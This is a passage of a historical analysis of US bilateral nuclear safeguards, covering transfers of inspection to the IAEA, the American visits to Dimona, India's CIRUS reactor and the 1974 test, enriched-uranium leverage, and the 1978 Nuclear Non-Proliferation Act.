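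In December 1964 Israel changed its mind and wanted to keep buying fuel directly from the United States, though it would still accept IAEA safeguards. American policy let recipients choose their channel of supply, so the AEC agreed. The amendment extended the agreement to April 1975 and provided that the two governments would promptly ask the IAEA to take over safeguards. Seaborg said only that Israel had decided this was to its advantage. The reason was probably red tape, which Smyth mentioned when another congressman asked why countries did not all buy through the Agency.

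Israel had in effect conceded in the summer of 1964, because any material bought through the IAEA was automatically subject to IAEA inspection. The December change concerned who would sell the fuel. During the 1964 talks, Israeli newspapers had suggested that the United States was pressuring Israel. When Price asked about this, Thomas replied that pressure was "a difficult word to define" but admitted that the Americans had made "a very firm case". The concession was also narrow, covering Nahal Soreq but not Israel's larger reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, which the United States had not supplied.

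### The foreign inspector or the Agency

India and Israel both agreed to admit American officials before they agreed to admit the IAEA's. During the Tarapur talks, India even suggested that the United States might stay involved while the Agency tried out its new rules for large reactors. India and Israel were probably not exceptional. Holifield said in 1962 that many governments preferred bilateral agreements and were sometimes difficult to steer towards the IAEA, and Smyth agreed.

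The IAEA's written rules for inspectors were in some ways less intrusive than the American ones. Under a directive that the agency's board approved in 1961, inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of each routine inspection. The host government could choose their ports, airports and routes, and could send its own officials with them everywhere. The American power agreement with Japan also allowed escorts, but it did not set a notice period or restrict the inspectors' routes. India and Israel nevertheless preferred American inspectors, which suggests that they cared more about who was inspecting than about how strict the rules were.

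These governments had good reason to care who inspected them. An American inspector worked for a government that they already dealt with on many other matters and that wanted good relations with them. An IAEA inspector might be a citizen of a rival state, and he reported to an organisation whose board of 25 governments always included the Soviet Union. India may also have seen American inspection as part of a bargain about one power station, and Agency inspection as an endorsement of a worldwide system it had opposed since 1955.

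But India and Israel had to accept American inspection to get American fuel, so their acceptance does not show that they were comfortable with it. Fischer thinks India and its supporters accepted the IAEA for the same reason, once it became clear that they had to in order to get American technology. India's complaint about equipment also applied to inspectors of any nationality. Moreover, most of this evidence comes from American officials, who had some interest in describing the objections as anxieties that would pass if the United States stood firm. Smyth said he knew part of India's position only by hearsay. In Europe, Euratom's members refused American inspectors as well as the IAEA's, which shows that states could object to inspectors simply for being foreign.

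### How a transfer worked

In 1956 the United States began to include a clause in its agreements that committed both governments only to consult about transferring safeguards to the IAEA. The IAEA had no safeguards system until it approved its first rules in January 1961, and the United States did not adopt a firm policy on transfer until after Smyth's report of 1962.

To begin a transfer, the United States and the recipient jointly asked the IAEA to take over safeguards. They and the agency's staff then drew up a trilateral agreement that specified what the IAEA would inspect and applied its formula for the number of visits. Once the IAEA's board approved the text, the agency inspected the American material by the same rules as material it had supplied itself. The bilateral agreement remained in force, so the United States went on supplying the fuel and the recipient was still bound by its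 promise of peaceful use.

The United States kept its inspection rights in reserve. The amendment that the Philippines signed in August 1963 provided for suspending them "during the time and to the extent that" the IAEA's safeguards applied, so they would come back into effect if the Agency stopped inspecting. A supplier's reserve rights of this kind are now known as fallback safeguards.

Recipients paid nothing extra for the transfer, because the IAEA had so far paid the whole cost of inspections. Willrich thought the cost negligible, but the board's members kept arguing about whether the states concerned should reimburse part of it.

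Japan signed the first trilateral agreement on 23 September 1963, less than three weeks after the Tarapur hearing. By April 1965 there were twelve such agreements, with Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, South Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, the Republic of China (Taiwan) and South Africa. Seaborg also told the committee that twenty partners had agreed to IAEA safeguards on what they received from the United States.

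The larger figure includes the twelve countries that had signed, and Brazil, India and Israel, which had agreed but not yet signed. The other five (Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo) had obtained American material through the IAEA, so its safeguards had applied from the start and the AEC had no inspections to hand over.

Israel's signature brought the number of trilateral agreements to thirteen by the end of June 1965, according to Willrich. Brazil and Turkey had promised to accept IAEA safeguards before their own short extensions ran out, and Sweden was ready to start talks. Other suppliers were following the American example. Britain had transferred its safeguards in Denmark and Japan to the IAEA, and the agency's board approved a similar agreement between Canada and Japan in September.

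The NPT reduced the importance of these agreements when it came into force in March 1970. A member without nuclear weapons had to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whoever had supplied it, so the Agency no longer needed a separate agreement for each American reactor. India and Israel stayed outside the treaty, so the IAEA's right to inspect American supplies there continued to depend on the agreements of the 1960s.

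### Safeguards after an agreement expired

Many bilateral agreements ran for only a few years, and it was unclear whether their safeguards still applied once the term ended. The Philippine agreement expired on 26 July 1963. The two governments signed a five-year extension on 7 August, but it still had to go before the Joint Committee for thirty days. In the meantime, the Philippines held an American reactor and American fuel with no agreement in force.

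The AEC told the committee not to worry because the safeguards and guaranties had a "continuing effect" after the agreement expired, which the Philippine government had acknowledged. It also cited that government's assurance that it would treat the reactor and fuel as subject to the agreement until the extension took effect. The AEC hardly needed this assurance if the safeguards did continue, but otherwise they depended on the goodwill of the recipient, which could have refused to give it. The AEC seems to have wanted both because it was not sure that its "continuing effect" argument would hold if a government disputed it.

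In April 1965, Seaborg relied on an assurance alone in Israel's case. Brazil's agreement also expired, which led Brazil and the United States to exchange notes. Ireland's expired in 1963, before its renewal took effect.

The AEC's use of short extensions made this problem worse. Each expiry date gave the AEC a chance to press a country to accept IAEA safeguards, but after that date the country could argue that it owed the United States nothing. No government made that argument, perhaps because they all wanted more fuel, but one that had decided to build a bomb might have waited for its agreement to expire.

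Early trilateral agreements did not continue safeguards indefinitely on the plutonium that reactors produced. According to Willrich, the first transfer agreement to do so was between Britain, Denmark and the IAEA, which the board approved in June 1965. The earlier limit mattered little at research reactors, which made only grams of plutonium a year. But at a power station like Tarapur, the stock of plutonium would be largest when the agreement ended, in 1993 in India's case.

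## Reactors the agreements did not cover: Dimona and CIRUS

An AEC or IAEA inspector at Nahal Soreq had the right to see what the United States had supplied to Israel and what Israel made with it. The pursuit rule extended this right to each later generation of material, but not to a plant with another supplier. A government could therefore comply with its agreement and still make bomb material elsewhere in the country. Israel and India both got the plutonium for their first nuclear devices from reactors that American inspectors had no right to inspect under any agreement.

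### Nahal Soreq and Dimona

Israel had two reactors by the mid-1960s. The reactor at Nahal Soreq produced 5 megawatts of heat, ran on American uranium enriched to 90 percent, and made almost no plutonium. AEC inspectors normally went there about every six months, until Israel agreed to let the IAEA take over. The reactor at Dimona came from France and ran on natural uranium, with a design power of 26 megawatts. At roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it could make about 9.5 kilograms in a year of continuous running, slightly more than a significant quantity.

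The American agreement with Israel gave no one the right to enter Dimona. On 29 April 1965, Representative Price asked Seaborg whether Israel planned to build any other reactors under the agreement, and Seaborg answered, accurately, that it did not. On 13 April, Brown (1965), an AEC administrator, had sent the Joint Committee's executive director a secret report on a visit to Dimona.

The United States had asked to see the reactor soon after discovering it in 1960. Americans visited in May 1961 and again, for 45 minutes, in September 1962. History News Network's *Concerned About Nuclear Weapons Potential, John F. Kennedy Pushed for Inspection* calls both visits stage-managed. In April 1963 President Kennedy asked for visits twice a year. In letters to two Israeli prime ministers, published in full by the National Security Archive (2019), he warned that American support for Israel could be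 "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. The second prime minister, Levi Eshkol, agreed in August to regular visits but did not commit to two a year.

The Americans negotiated their visits to Dimona and had no treaty right to make them. Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister, thought a sovereign nation did not have to accept inspection by a country that had not helped build the reactor. He was correct by the logic of the bilateral agreements, which tied inspection to supply.

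The AEC did not want its own inspectors to visit Dimona. Charles Thomas of the State Department suggested that the men who inspected Nahal Soreq could go there on the same trip, but the AEC feared that other governments would then suspect its inspectors of spying. It proposed sending other technical experts instead, but admitted that they would lack the internal records needed to account for the nuclear material and that their visits "would not provide assurance" against military use. The AEC was probably right to protect inspectors who needed to be welcome in many countries. But Washington knew before the yearly visits began that they could not settle what Kennedy wanted to know.

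American visits were also too infrequent. State Department officials estimated that a reactor of this size would discharge its fuel about every two years if used for research, but about every six months if used to produce as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. According to an American memorandum quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA required at least two inspections a year for such a reactor, with far more complete controls than Israel would allow. The Americans came once a year, so Israel could have completed a cycle of weapons fuel between visits.

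Kennedy had also wanted a visit before the reactor started, because some parts would become inaccessible afterwards. Eshkol offered one for late 1963. The team arrived on 18 January 1964, and the Israelis said the reactor had started on 26 December. The website of Israel's atomic energy commission gives July 1963 as the start of operations. If that date is right, the reactor was already running when Eshkol made his offer.

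### What the teams saw

The 1964 visit to Dimona lasted about 11 hours, according to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021). The next three visits were similar.

| Visit to Dimona | Limits on the team | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 1964 | One day; Israel would not name the foreign source of 20 tons of uranium concentrate | No sign of weapons work, but an ambitious project for Israel |
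| 30 January 1965 | 10½ hours; no cameras; no questions about foreign uranium | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme at the site |
| 2 April 1966 | Nearly 11 hours; nobody could say where the Argentine uranium was | No evidence of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" of 3 kg of plutonium |
| 22 April 1967 | No instruments, photographs or samples | No reprocessing plant and no grounds for suspicion |

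All four dates were Saturdays, the Jewish Sabbath. In 1965 the team asked to start on Friday afternoon, but the Israelis replied that too many people would still be at work and would have to learn why the Americans had come. The team therefore had to see a site with some 1,000 employees in one day. It cut lunch from an hour and a half to half an hour to fit in two plants the Israeli schedule had left out, and sometimes broke off conversations with scientists rather rudely.

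The 1966 team did the most accounting. It added up all the uranium at the site from the plant's records and a partial count, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966). Israel had received 40.96 tonnes at Dimona, and the team's list came to 40.98. The totals nearly matched only because the list included 2.6 tonnes entered as waste and processing losses, which nobody could count.

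A larger gap was that the balance covered only the uranium Israel had declared at Dimona. The Americans knew that Israel had bought another 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina. In 1965 their hosts ruled questions about foreign uranium "outside the scope of this visit". In 1966 the site's new director, Joseph Tulipman, acted as though he had never heard of the purchase. The team warned that Israel could run this uranium through the reactor between visits without being caught, as long as the reactor appeared little used. At the rate at which Dimona's declared fuel was accumulating plutonium by 1967, 80 tonnes of concentrate could have yielded at least four significant quantities.

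The team also checked the room that Israel had once set aside for a small reprocessing plant. It found air filters stored there and judged the room, about 6 by 12 metres, too small for such a plant. The 1964 team had described a space about 15 metres square, so the two teams may not have seen the same room.

The 1967 team wanted to take smears, wipes of surfaces that a laboratory can test for traces of radioactive material. Smears might have revealed plutonium carried on shoes or equipment from a part of the site the team did not see. Amos De-Shalit, a physicist who represented the prime minister, checked with someone else and then refused, because the original arrangement for the visits ruled out sampling. The *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) records that the Israelis again said they would build no reprocessing plant at Dimona.

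By then the used fuel in the storage pool contained about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium, and the fuel in the reactor contained about 6 more. Israel had told Kennedy that France controlled the fuel and would take it back after use, an arrangement like the Soviet one in Eastern Europe. More than three years after the reactor started, the used fuel was still there. Tulipman blamed legal restrictions in both countries for the delay. The team urged Washington to make every effort to witness the shipment, because the risk of diversion would last as long as the fuel stayed in Israel.

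### What the teams missed

Israel had an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona that none of the American inspection teams learned of, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). Cohen and Burr describe the plant as six storeys deep. Their Majalla article, *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, describes weeks of camouflage before each visit and dates Israel's first nuclear devices to the eve of the June 1967 war. The 1967 inspection team had left about six weeks earlier.

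The teams considered that their hosts might be deceiving them. In its 1964 report, the team suggested inspecting on two days, a week apart, or with two teams working at once, but wrote that even this "would not prove that the facility was being used only for peaceful purposes". In 1966 the team called deception unlikely but asked intelligence agencies to keep watching the whole country for a second reactor or a chemical plant. These sensible warnings would have been more useful if the main conclusions had been less reassuring.

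People who had not toured Dimona sometimes judged it better than those who had. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen 2024) describes a December 1960 report by a committee of American intelligence agencies, which stated that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. Later intelligence reports treated the point as open until the late 1960s. A January 1963 estimate found no evidence for or against a reprocessing plant, but its forecast that Israel would have a very limited weapons capability by 1967 or 1968 was close. *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (Cohen 2020) reports that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli officials in January 1965 and told American diplomats he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project.

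The visits also did some harm, because Washington used them to reassure Arab governments. An American ambassador told Kennedy in 1963 that past assurances about the reactor had helped to calm those governments. President Johnson wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visits showed that Dimona was peaceful. Eshkol objected because he preferred to keep Nasser uncertain.

The last visit was in July 1969. According to the record of a meeting in August, summarised in *Americans Visit Dimona*, the American team had concluded that its government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". The visits ended after President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding about Israel's nuclear status. Because the visits were not a right under an agreement, Nixon could stop them without amending or ignoring one. American officials had regarded them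 as a temporary substitute until the IAEA could monitor Dimona, but Cohen and Burr (2015) note that it never has.

### Heavy water for CIRUS

India made promises to two suppliers about CIRUS, its reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada provided the reactor as foreign aid under an agreement of 28 April 1956. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises that agreement as limiting the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water, the moderator the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. CIRUS stands for Canada, India, Reactor and United States.

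CIRUS was a poor design to supply to a country that might want a bomb. It was a copy of Canada's 40-megawatt NRX, which, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, Canada had built to make plutonium for American weapons. At one gram per megawatt-day, a reactor of that size could make up to 14.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, nearly two significant quantities.

*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable (Schneider 1974), quotes India's assurance to the United States that it would use the heavy water in connection with "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". But neither supplier could send inspectors to check what India did with the plutonium. The United States had already obtained a right to observe from Turkey and Israel in 1955, for much less dangerous reactors, so it is a weak excuse that Canada negotiated in 1956, before anyone put much stress on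 safeguards. If the United States had supplied the heavy water on the terms of its 1958 agreement with Japan, both CIRUS and its plutonium would have come under inspection.

In 1970, before the test, American officials told India in a diplomatic note that they would not consider the use of CIRUS plutonium in nuclear explosives to be peaceful. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Inspectors would therefore have needed access to the plants that handled the reactor's fuel as well as to the reactor itself.

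India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test surprised Washington. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an American post-mortem, which found that officials had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority and that intelligence agencies had not been looking for a test. The United States had no inspectors at CIRUS and little other information to make up for their absence.

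### Whether India broke its promise

India maintained that it had broken no obligation. Its 1956 contracts did not mention explosives, and in the following years the United States studied nuclear explosions for excavation and gas extraction. An Indian official could reasonably have argued that "peaceful purposes" covered whatever the two governments considered peaceful in 1956.

The American note of 1970 weakens this argument but does not defeat it. India could no longer claim to have misunderstood the American view, but one party to a contract cannot change its meaning by sending a letter fourteen years later. India's later admission is more damaging. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, in a report described in Dawn's *Delhi violated N-commitment* (2006), that India now acknowledges it tested a weapon design. If so, the test was not peaceful even by India's own definition.

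India had a separate defence on the heavy water. Robert Joseph, an American under secretary of state, told the Senate in 2006 that CIRUS also contained India's own heavy water and some from a third country. According to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*, Washington examined whether India had broken the contract after the test and found that "a conclusive answer was not possible".

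Nobody can assign a gram of plutonium to one batch of moderator, because the whole volume slows the neutrons. The pursuit rule would have avoided this problem by covering all the plutonium, but the 1956 assurance did not include it, so India could argue about whose heavy water had helped make the plutonium. A plain reading of the assurance still favours the Americans, since they supplied the water to run the reactor and the reactor made the plutonium.

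Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test. According to a feature in Dawn (2006), India decided that year to shut CIRUS down rather than open it to international inspectors.

### Whether inspected supplies were the source

Safeguards failed at Dimona mainly because they did not cover it. The reactor, its French fuel and the Argentine uranium were all outside the American agreement, and inspections at Nahal Soreq, however thorough, would not have found them. Only a right to inspect everything nuclear in the country would have helped. The NPT later created such a right, but Israel did not join.

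The visits were an attempt to fill this gap, and they failed because the teams could not verify what their hosts told them. The teams had one day a year, could take no samples and never got an answer about the Argentine uranium.

CIRUS was a different case, because India's promises covered the reactor but the suppliers had no right to check whether India kept them. An inspector could have reported that India was separating plutonium without a convincing civilian use for it, and Canada and the United States could have objected before the test, though inspection would not have settled whether an explosion can be peaceful.

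A defender of bilateral safeguards could point out that, as far as the records show, neither Israel nor India made its bomb from material that American inspectors were counting. Nahal Soreq made almost no plutonium, and in 1966 Israel was preparing to return the reactor's used fuel to the United States, where the AEC could measure it. India had far more plutonium in the safeguarded used fuel at Tarapur, but took what it needed from CIRUS.

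This does not show that inspection deterred either government, because both had a better source of plutonium. Dimona and CIRUS could produce lightly irradiated natural uranium, which yields plutonium more suitable for weapons than power station fuel does. Stronger evidence of deterrence comes from the early 1980s, when, according to Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, India left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years because importing heavy water for it would have meant restricting it to peaceful use. India would have had little reason to wait if it had expected to ignore such conditions.

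The defence also holds only for inspected supplies. The heavy water in CIRUS was American, and it very probably helped to make the plutonium for the 1974 device. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, Leventhal (2005) argues that Congress would not have passed the stricter export law of 1978 if this had not been discovered.

Dimona also received American help that inspectors did not count. By 1966 its research programmes shared aims and staff with Nahal Soreq and the Weizmann Institute, and American government agencies were funding some of its work through the two institutions. The 1966 team cited these ties as one reason it believed Israel was not making weapons material there.

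## Enriched uranium as leverage, 1955 to 1980

Dimona and CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so the United States had no fuel deliveries to withhold when it objected to what Israel or India did with the reactors. It had much more influence over countries whose reactors needed enriched uranium, because for about fifteen years it was the only practical Western source. In 1966 the AEC named Britain as the only other supplier, and Britain was about to buy 8,000 kilograms of American U-235.

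### Low prices and large promises

The AEC enriched uranium at three plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, which the government had built for its weapons programme. A competitor had to build its own. In 1974 a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel estimated that one new plant would cost nearly $3 billion, and construction took about eight years.

The AEC published its first price list for foreign buyers in August 1955. Uranium enriched to 20 percent cost $25 for each gram of U-235 it contained, and in November 1956 the price fell to about $16. The 6 kilograms of U-235 that Turkey or Israel could lease were worth $150,000 at first and about $96,000 after the price cut. American grants for research reactors made the offer even cheaper. For power reactors, the AEC offered to buy back plutonium at $12 a gram. A reactor like Yankee could have earned about $1.2 million a year this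 way, which gave its owner a financial reason to sell the material that worried the AEC most.

By law, the President decided how much U-235 the AEC could distribute. Eisenhower announced the first large allocation on 22 February 1956, as he noted in the White House's July 1957 *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*. His successors kept raising the total. Kennedy described the purpose as "continuing assurance" of supply in his 1961 *Statement by the President on Making Additional Uranium-235 Available for Peaceful Uses*.

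| Announced | U-235 for use abroad (kg) | U-235 for use at home (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| July 1957 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| September 1961 | 65,000 | 100,000 |
| July 1963 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| February 1966 | 250,000 | 300,000 |

Actual deliveries were much smaller. Even if the $117.5 million of material shipped abroad by the end of 1964 had all been U-235 at the 1956 price, it would have amounted to some 7,300 kilograms, or about a twentieth of the foreign allocation at the time. In an explanation accompanying Johnson's 1966 *Statement by the President Announcing an Increase in Enriched Uranium*, Seaborg said that an allocation covered a reactor's first core, the fuel it would burn over the term of the agreement, and the material in fabrication, cooling and reprocessing, so the AEC might take decades to deliver it all. American influence came mostly from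 this undelivered fuel, because a country that had built a power station around it had to stay on good terms with the supplier.

In a statement that Congress printed with its 1966 hearings, the AEC acknowledged a "natural reluctance" to rely on one foreign source for a large part of a country's electricity. It therefore offered foreign customers long-term supply at the prices American utilities paid, and did not require them to buy American reactors. Seaborg told the committee that the United States was trying not to bargain over each case, because doing so would make buyers lose confidence in its supply.

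These promises conflicted with the use of fuel as leverage. A threat to stop deliveries works only if the customer believes it, and that belief gives the customer good reason to look for another supplier. While there was no other supplier, the AEC could mostly ignore the problem.

The British purchase shows that the United States could use enriched uranium to obtain inspections, but only to a point. Britain had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment plant, yet it agreed to ask the IAEA to inspect the power reactors that would use the 8,000 kilograms. It did not accept inspection for another 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it was to receive for research over ten years, and the United States settled for a promise of peaceful use. A member of the committee called the arrangement a "Missouri Compromise", and the State Department's witness agreed.

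### Reactors that ran on natural uranium

A country could avoid the American terms by choosing a reactor that did not need enriched fuel. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so reactors that use it need fuel enriched to 2 or 3 percent U-235. Graphite and heavy water absorb far fewer, so a reactor built around either can run on natural uranium.

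Britain and France built their first power stations to run on natural uranium, and Canada developed a heavy-water design that did the same. India chose Canadian reactors for Rajasthan after accepting American ones at Tarapur. Pakistan also bought from Canada, and Argentina ordered a heavy-water reactor from West Germany in 1968. All three countries stayed out of the NPT in the 1970s. Secrecy was not the only reason to choose these reactors, since India and Argentina had their own uranium and did not want to import fuel for decades. But the United States had the least influence over the governments that cared most about independence.

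Reactors fueled with natural uranium had larger cores, and the heavy water that some of them used was expensive. At the $28 a pound that the AEC charged in 1955, the 200 tons that India later ordered from the Soviet Union would have cost roughly $12 million. The seller of a reactor or of heavy water could also demand safeguards, as Canada did at Rajasthan. Most countries therefore chose enriched fuel, and France itself switched to American-type reactors in 1969. GAO estimated in 1975 that more than 90 percent of the world's power reactors would depend on enriched uranium in that decade.

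### The order book closes

In 1969 the AEC began to enrich uranium that customers supplied, so a utility could buy natural uranium wherever it liked and pay the AEC only for enriching it. The AEC charged per separative work unit, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. By 1975 the price was $42.10 a unit. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, so enrichment cost its owner roughly $4.2 million annually.

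The AEC tightened its terms in May 1973 because it wanted firmer forecasts of demand. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit to at least ten years of purchases. In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported little interest among European utilities, partly because two European enrichment projects were taking shape and partly because few utilities had firm orders for power stations.

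European customers then rushed to sign contracts. Anyone who wanted fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 needed a contract by 30 June 1974, and 33 requests arrived from Western Europe by that date. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but thought that the oil crisis had enlarged nuclear programmes and that the European plants were looking less certain. The AEC had already suspended contract signing on 9 June.

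| Power stations to be fuelled (megawatts) | American | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | 205,000 | 68,000 | 273,000 |
| Requests pending | 16,000 | 75,000 | 91,000 |
| Total | 221,000 | 143,000 | 364,000 |

The three plants could support about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if operators used more natural uranium for each unit of product. The AEC exempted Nixon's recent promises in the Middle East from the suspension. In late June, weeks after India's test, it signed provisional contracts for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, although each still needed a suitable cooperation agreement.

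In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission signed standard contracts for all 15 American requests and offered them for 33 of the 78 foreign ones. Serving customers in order of arrival would have given Japan 25 standard contracts and Western Europe one, so the commission moved five from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. The other 45 foreign contracts were conditional on American regulators approving recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, which would have stretched the uranium supply. This made fuel for American allies depend on a trade in separated plutonium. Nixon promised to honour the conditional contracts even without that approval, but nobody had committed to building the enrichment plant this would eventually require.

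The AEC then stopped taking long-term orders and left new capacity to private industry. It had 323,000 megawatts under contract at that point, according to a transcript published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Customers could turn to other suppliers. The Soviet Union, which had signed its first enrichment contract with France in 1971, was offering Western Europe and Japan prices slightly below the AEC's and more flexible terms. Even General Electric wanted to buy Soviet enrichment services, according to an AEC letter of April 1974 listed in the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974). Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and formed Urenco to do so. In 1973 France organised Eurodif, with Italy, Belgium and Spain among its partners, to build a large plant at Tricastin, which began production in 1979.

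The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from late 1974, says that selling enrichment had let the United States impose safeguards even on foreign-made reactors, since American fuel required an agreement for cooperation. The need to refuel regularly then helped to enforce the agreement. The group thought that the "contracting gap" was putting this leverage at risk by driving customers to other suppliers and to enrichment plants of their own.

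### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Congress responded to the Indian test by demanding more from the remaining customers. In March 1978 it passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act*, which rewrote Section 123 and closed several gaps that recipients had found, or could have found, in the older agreements.

| Weakness in earlier agreements | Condition in the 1978 Act |
|---|---|
| Safeguards might lapse when the agreement expired | They last as long as the recipient has the material or equipment |
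| The statute did not mention plutonium made from American supplies | Safeguards and the peaceful-use promise cover it |
| A government could call a test peaceful | No use in any nuclear explosive device |
| The right to take supplies back varied | The United States can require return if a state without nuclear weapons tests a device or ends IAEA safeguards |
| Other plants in the country stayed closed | A state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities |

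The last condition, full-scope safeguards, would have covered Dimona and CIRUS if Israel and India had accepted it. Recipients had to guarantee most of the other conditions, but the Act made this one a requirement for continued supply, so a country that refused inspection of its own reactors would lose its US fuel supply even though it had broken no promise to the United States.

The Act also set conditions for each export licence, whatever the agreement provided, including American approval before the recipient reprocessed the fuel. Full-scope safeguards became a licensing condition for applications filed from September 1979, or for first shipments from March 1980. The NRC had to find that an export met the conditions. If it refused a licence, the President could authorise the shipment, but Congress could block it within sixty days by a vote of both houses. Another section ended exports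 to a country that tested a nuclear device after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not trigger the ban.

In return, Congress offered an assured supply of nuclear fuel. The Act called for an international fuel authority and proposals for a stockpile large enough to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that these assurances had either not materialised or offered other countries little incentive. An American offer to store limited amounts of foreign spent fuel, which might have made reprocessing less attractive, had also produced no results after three years.

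The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the President to start renegotiating existing agreements immediately. Officials concentrated on the countries most likely to agree, such as Australia, which had no power reactors and wanted safeguards on the uranium it exported. Australia signed a new agreement in 1979. GAO found that other governments were generally reluctant and that most of the renegotiations were unfinished. Renegotiation offered these governments little, because their existing agreements already entitled them to American supply, and Congress was asking them to accept less favorable terms to keep it.

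### Tarapur fuel

India had the strongest complaint. In 1963 it had agreed to run Tarapur only on American fuel in return for long-term supply, and it had put the station under IAEA safeguards as promised. An American law now required it to accept safeguards on the rest of its nuclear programme, which it had refused to do for twenty years.

The NRC split evenly in April 1978 over a shipment of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and President Carter authorised it himself. In May 1980 the commissioners unanimously refused licences for about 38 more tons. Carter overrode them, arguing that a refusal would damage relations with India and put the existing controls at Tarapur at risk. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate rejected the resolution 48 to 46, so the export could go ahead.

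The risk to existing controls was a serious argument against cutting off fuel. If the United States broke its supply promise, India could claim to be free of its own promises, including the one to get American consent before reprocessing the used fuel. Each government therefore had leverage over the other. Tarapur had been running for more than ten years, and even at half the output that Yankee's rate would imply for its two reactors, it had made about a tonne of plutonium, or more than 100 significant quantities.

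In July 1982 Reagan and Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, agreed that France would supply Tarapur's fuel instead of the United States. IAEA safeguards stayed on the station, and the 1963 agreement remained in force. The United States kept its law intact without India accepting full-scope safeguards, which would have opened its other plants to inspection. The safeguards at Tarapur survived the change of supplier partly because France was willing to continue them, and they might have ended under a supplier that asked for none.

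### Europe's exemption

Euratom resisted too, and had more to bargain with than India. Its 1958 agreement gave the United States no veto over reprocessing in Europe. France and Britain had reprocessing plants and expected to earn money from foreign customers, so a veto would have given Washington a say in an established industry. Euratom also held that Congress could not change a valid agreement by passing a law.

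The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 let trade with a "group of nations" continue for two years if the group agreed within thirty days to negotiate, and the President could then extend the exemption a year at a time. Euratom missed the deadline, and American exports to it stopped until it agreed to talks in July 1978. The talks did not produce the right of consent that the Act required. Carter extended the exemption in 1980, and later presidents renewed it every year until the two sides signed a new agreement in 1995. By 1981 GAO thought the annual decision might be an irritant that served no useful purpose.

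The contrast with India was awkward, because the United States had threatened to stop fuel to a country that was honouring its safeguards at Tarapur, while it exempted close allies from a different part of the same law. The cases were not equivalent, since India had tested a nuclear device and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons already had full-scope safeguards. The size of the European market also mattered, since American companies would have lost it if Europe had bought from Urenco, Eurodif or the Soviet Union, as it could have done.

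### Compliance and lost customers

There is good evidence that American supply led countries to accept safeguards when the conditions applied only to what the United States had supplied. India accepted the principle of IAEA inspection at Tarapur, Israel accepted inspection at Nahal Soreq, and Britain accepted it for reactors that nobody else had a right to inspect. In the 1970s the prospect of losing American fuel also helped to bring Euratom's members into the NPT. Some of these countries might have accepted inspection anyway, and the officials who praised the leverage in 1974 were arguing for more American enrichment plants. But India and Israel resisted inspection until their fuel supply depended on accepting it.

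The evidence that cut-offs drove customers away is more mixed. Urenco's founders signed their treaty four years before the AEC stopped taking new enrichment orders, and Eurodif was also founded before then. Europeans wanted their own enrichment industry whether or not the United States was reliable. The AEC stopped taking orders because it had not built enough capacity, not to punish anyone, though the decision strengthened the Europeans' case and probably lost the Americans later orders. South Africa likewise announced its enrichment project in 1970, before the United States stopped supplying the country's Safari-1 research reactor in the mid-1970s. South Africa began making its own highly enriched fuel after that.

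Brazil is a better example of a customer lost to uncertainty about American supply. It was among the countries waiting for American contracts in 1974. In June 1975 it agreed to buy West German reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States would not have sold. Brazil had long wanted to control its own fuel supply, so the American delays may only have hastened the decision, but they gave its government a convincing public reason for it.

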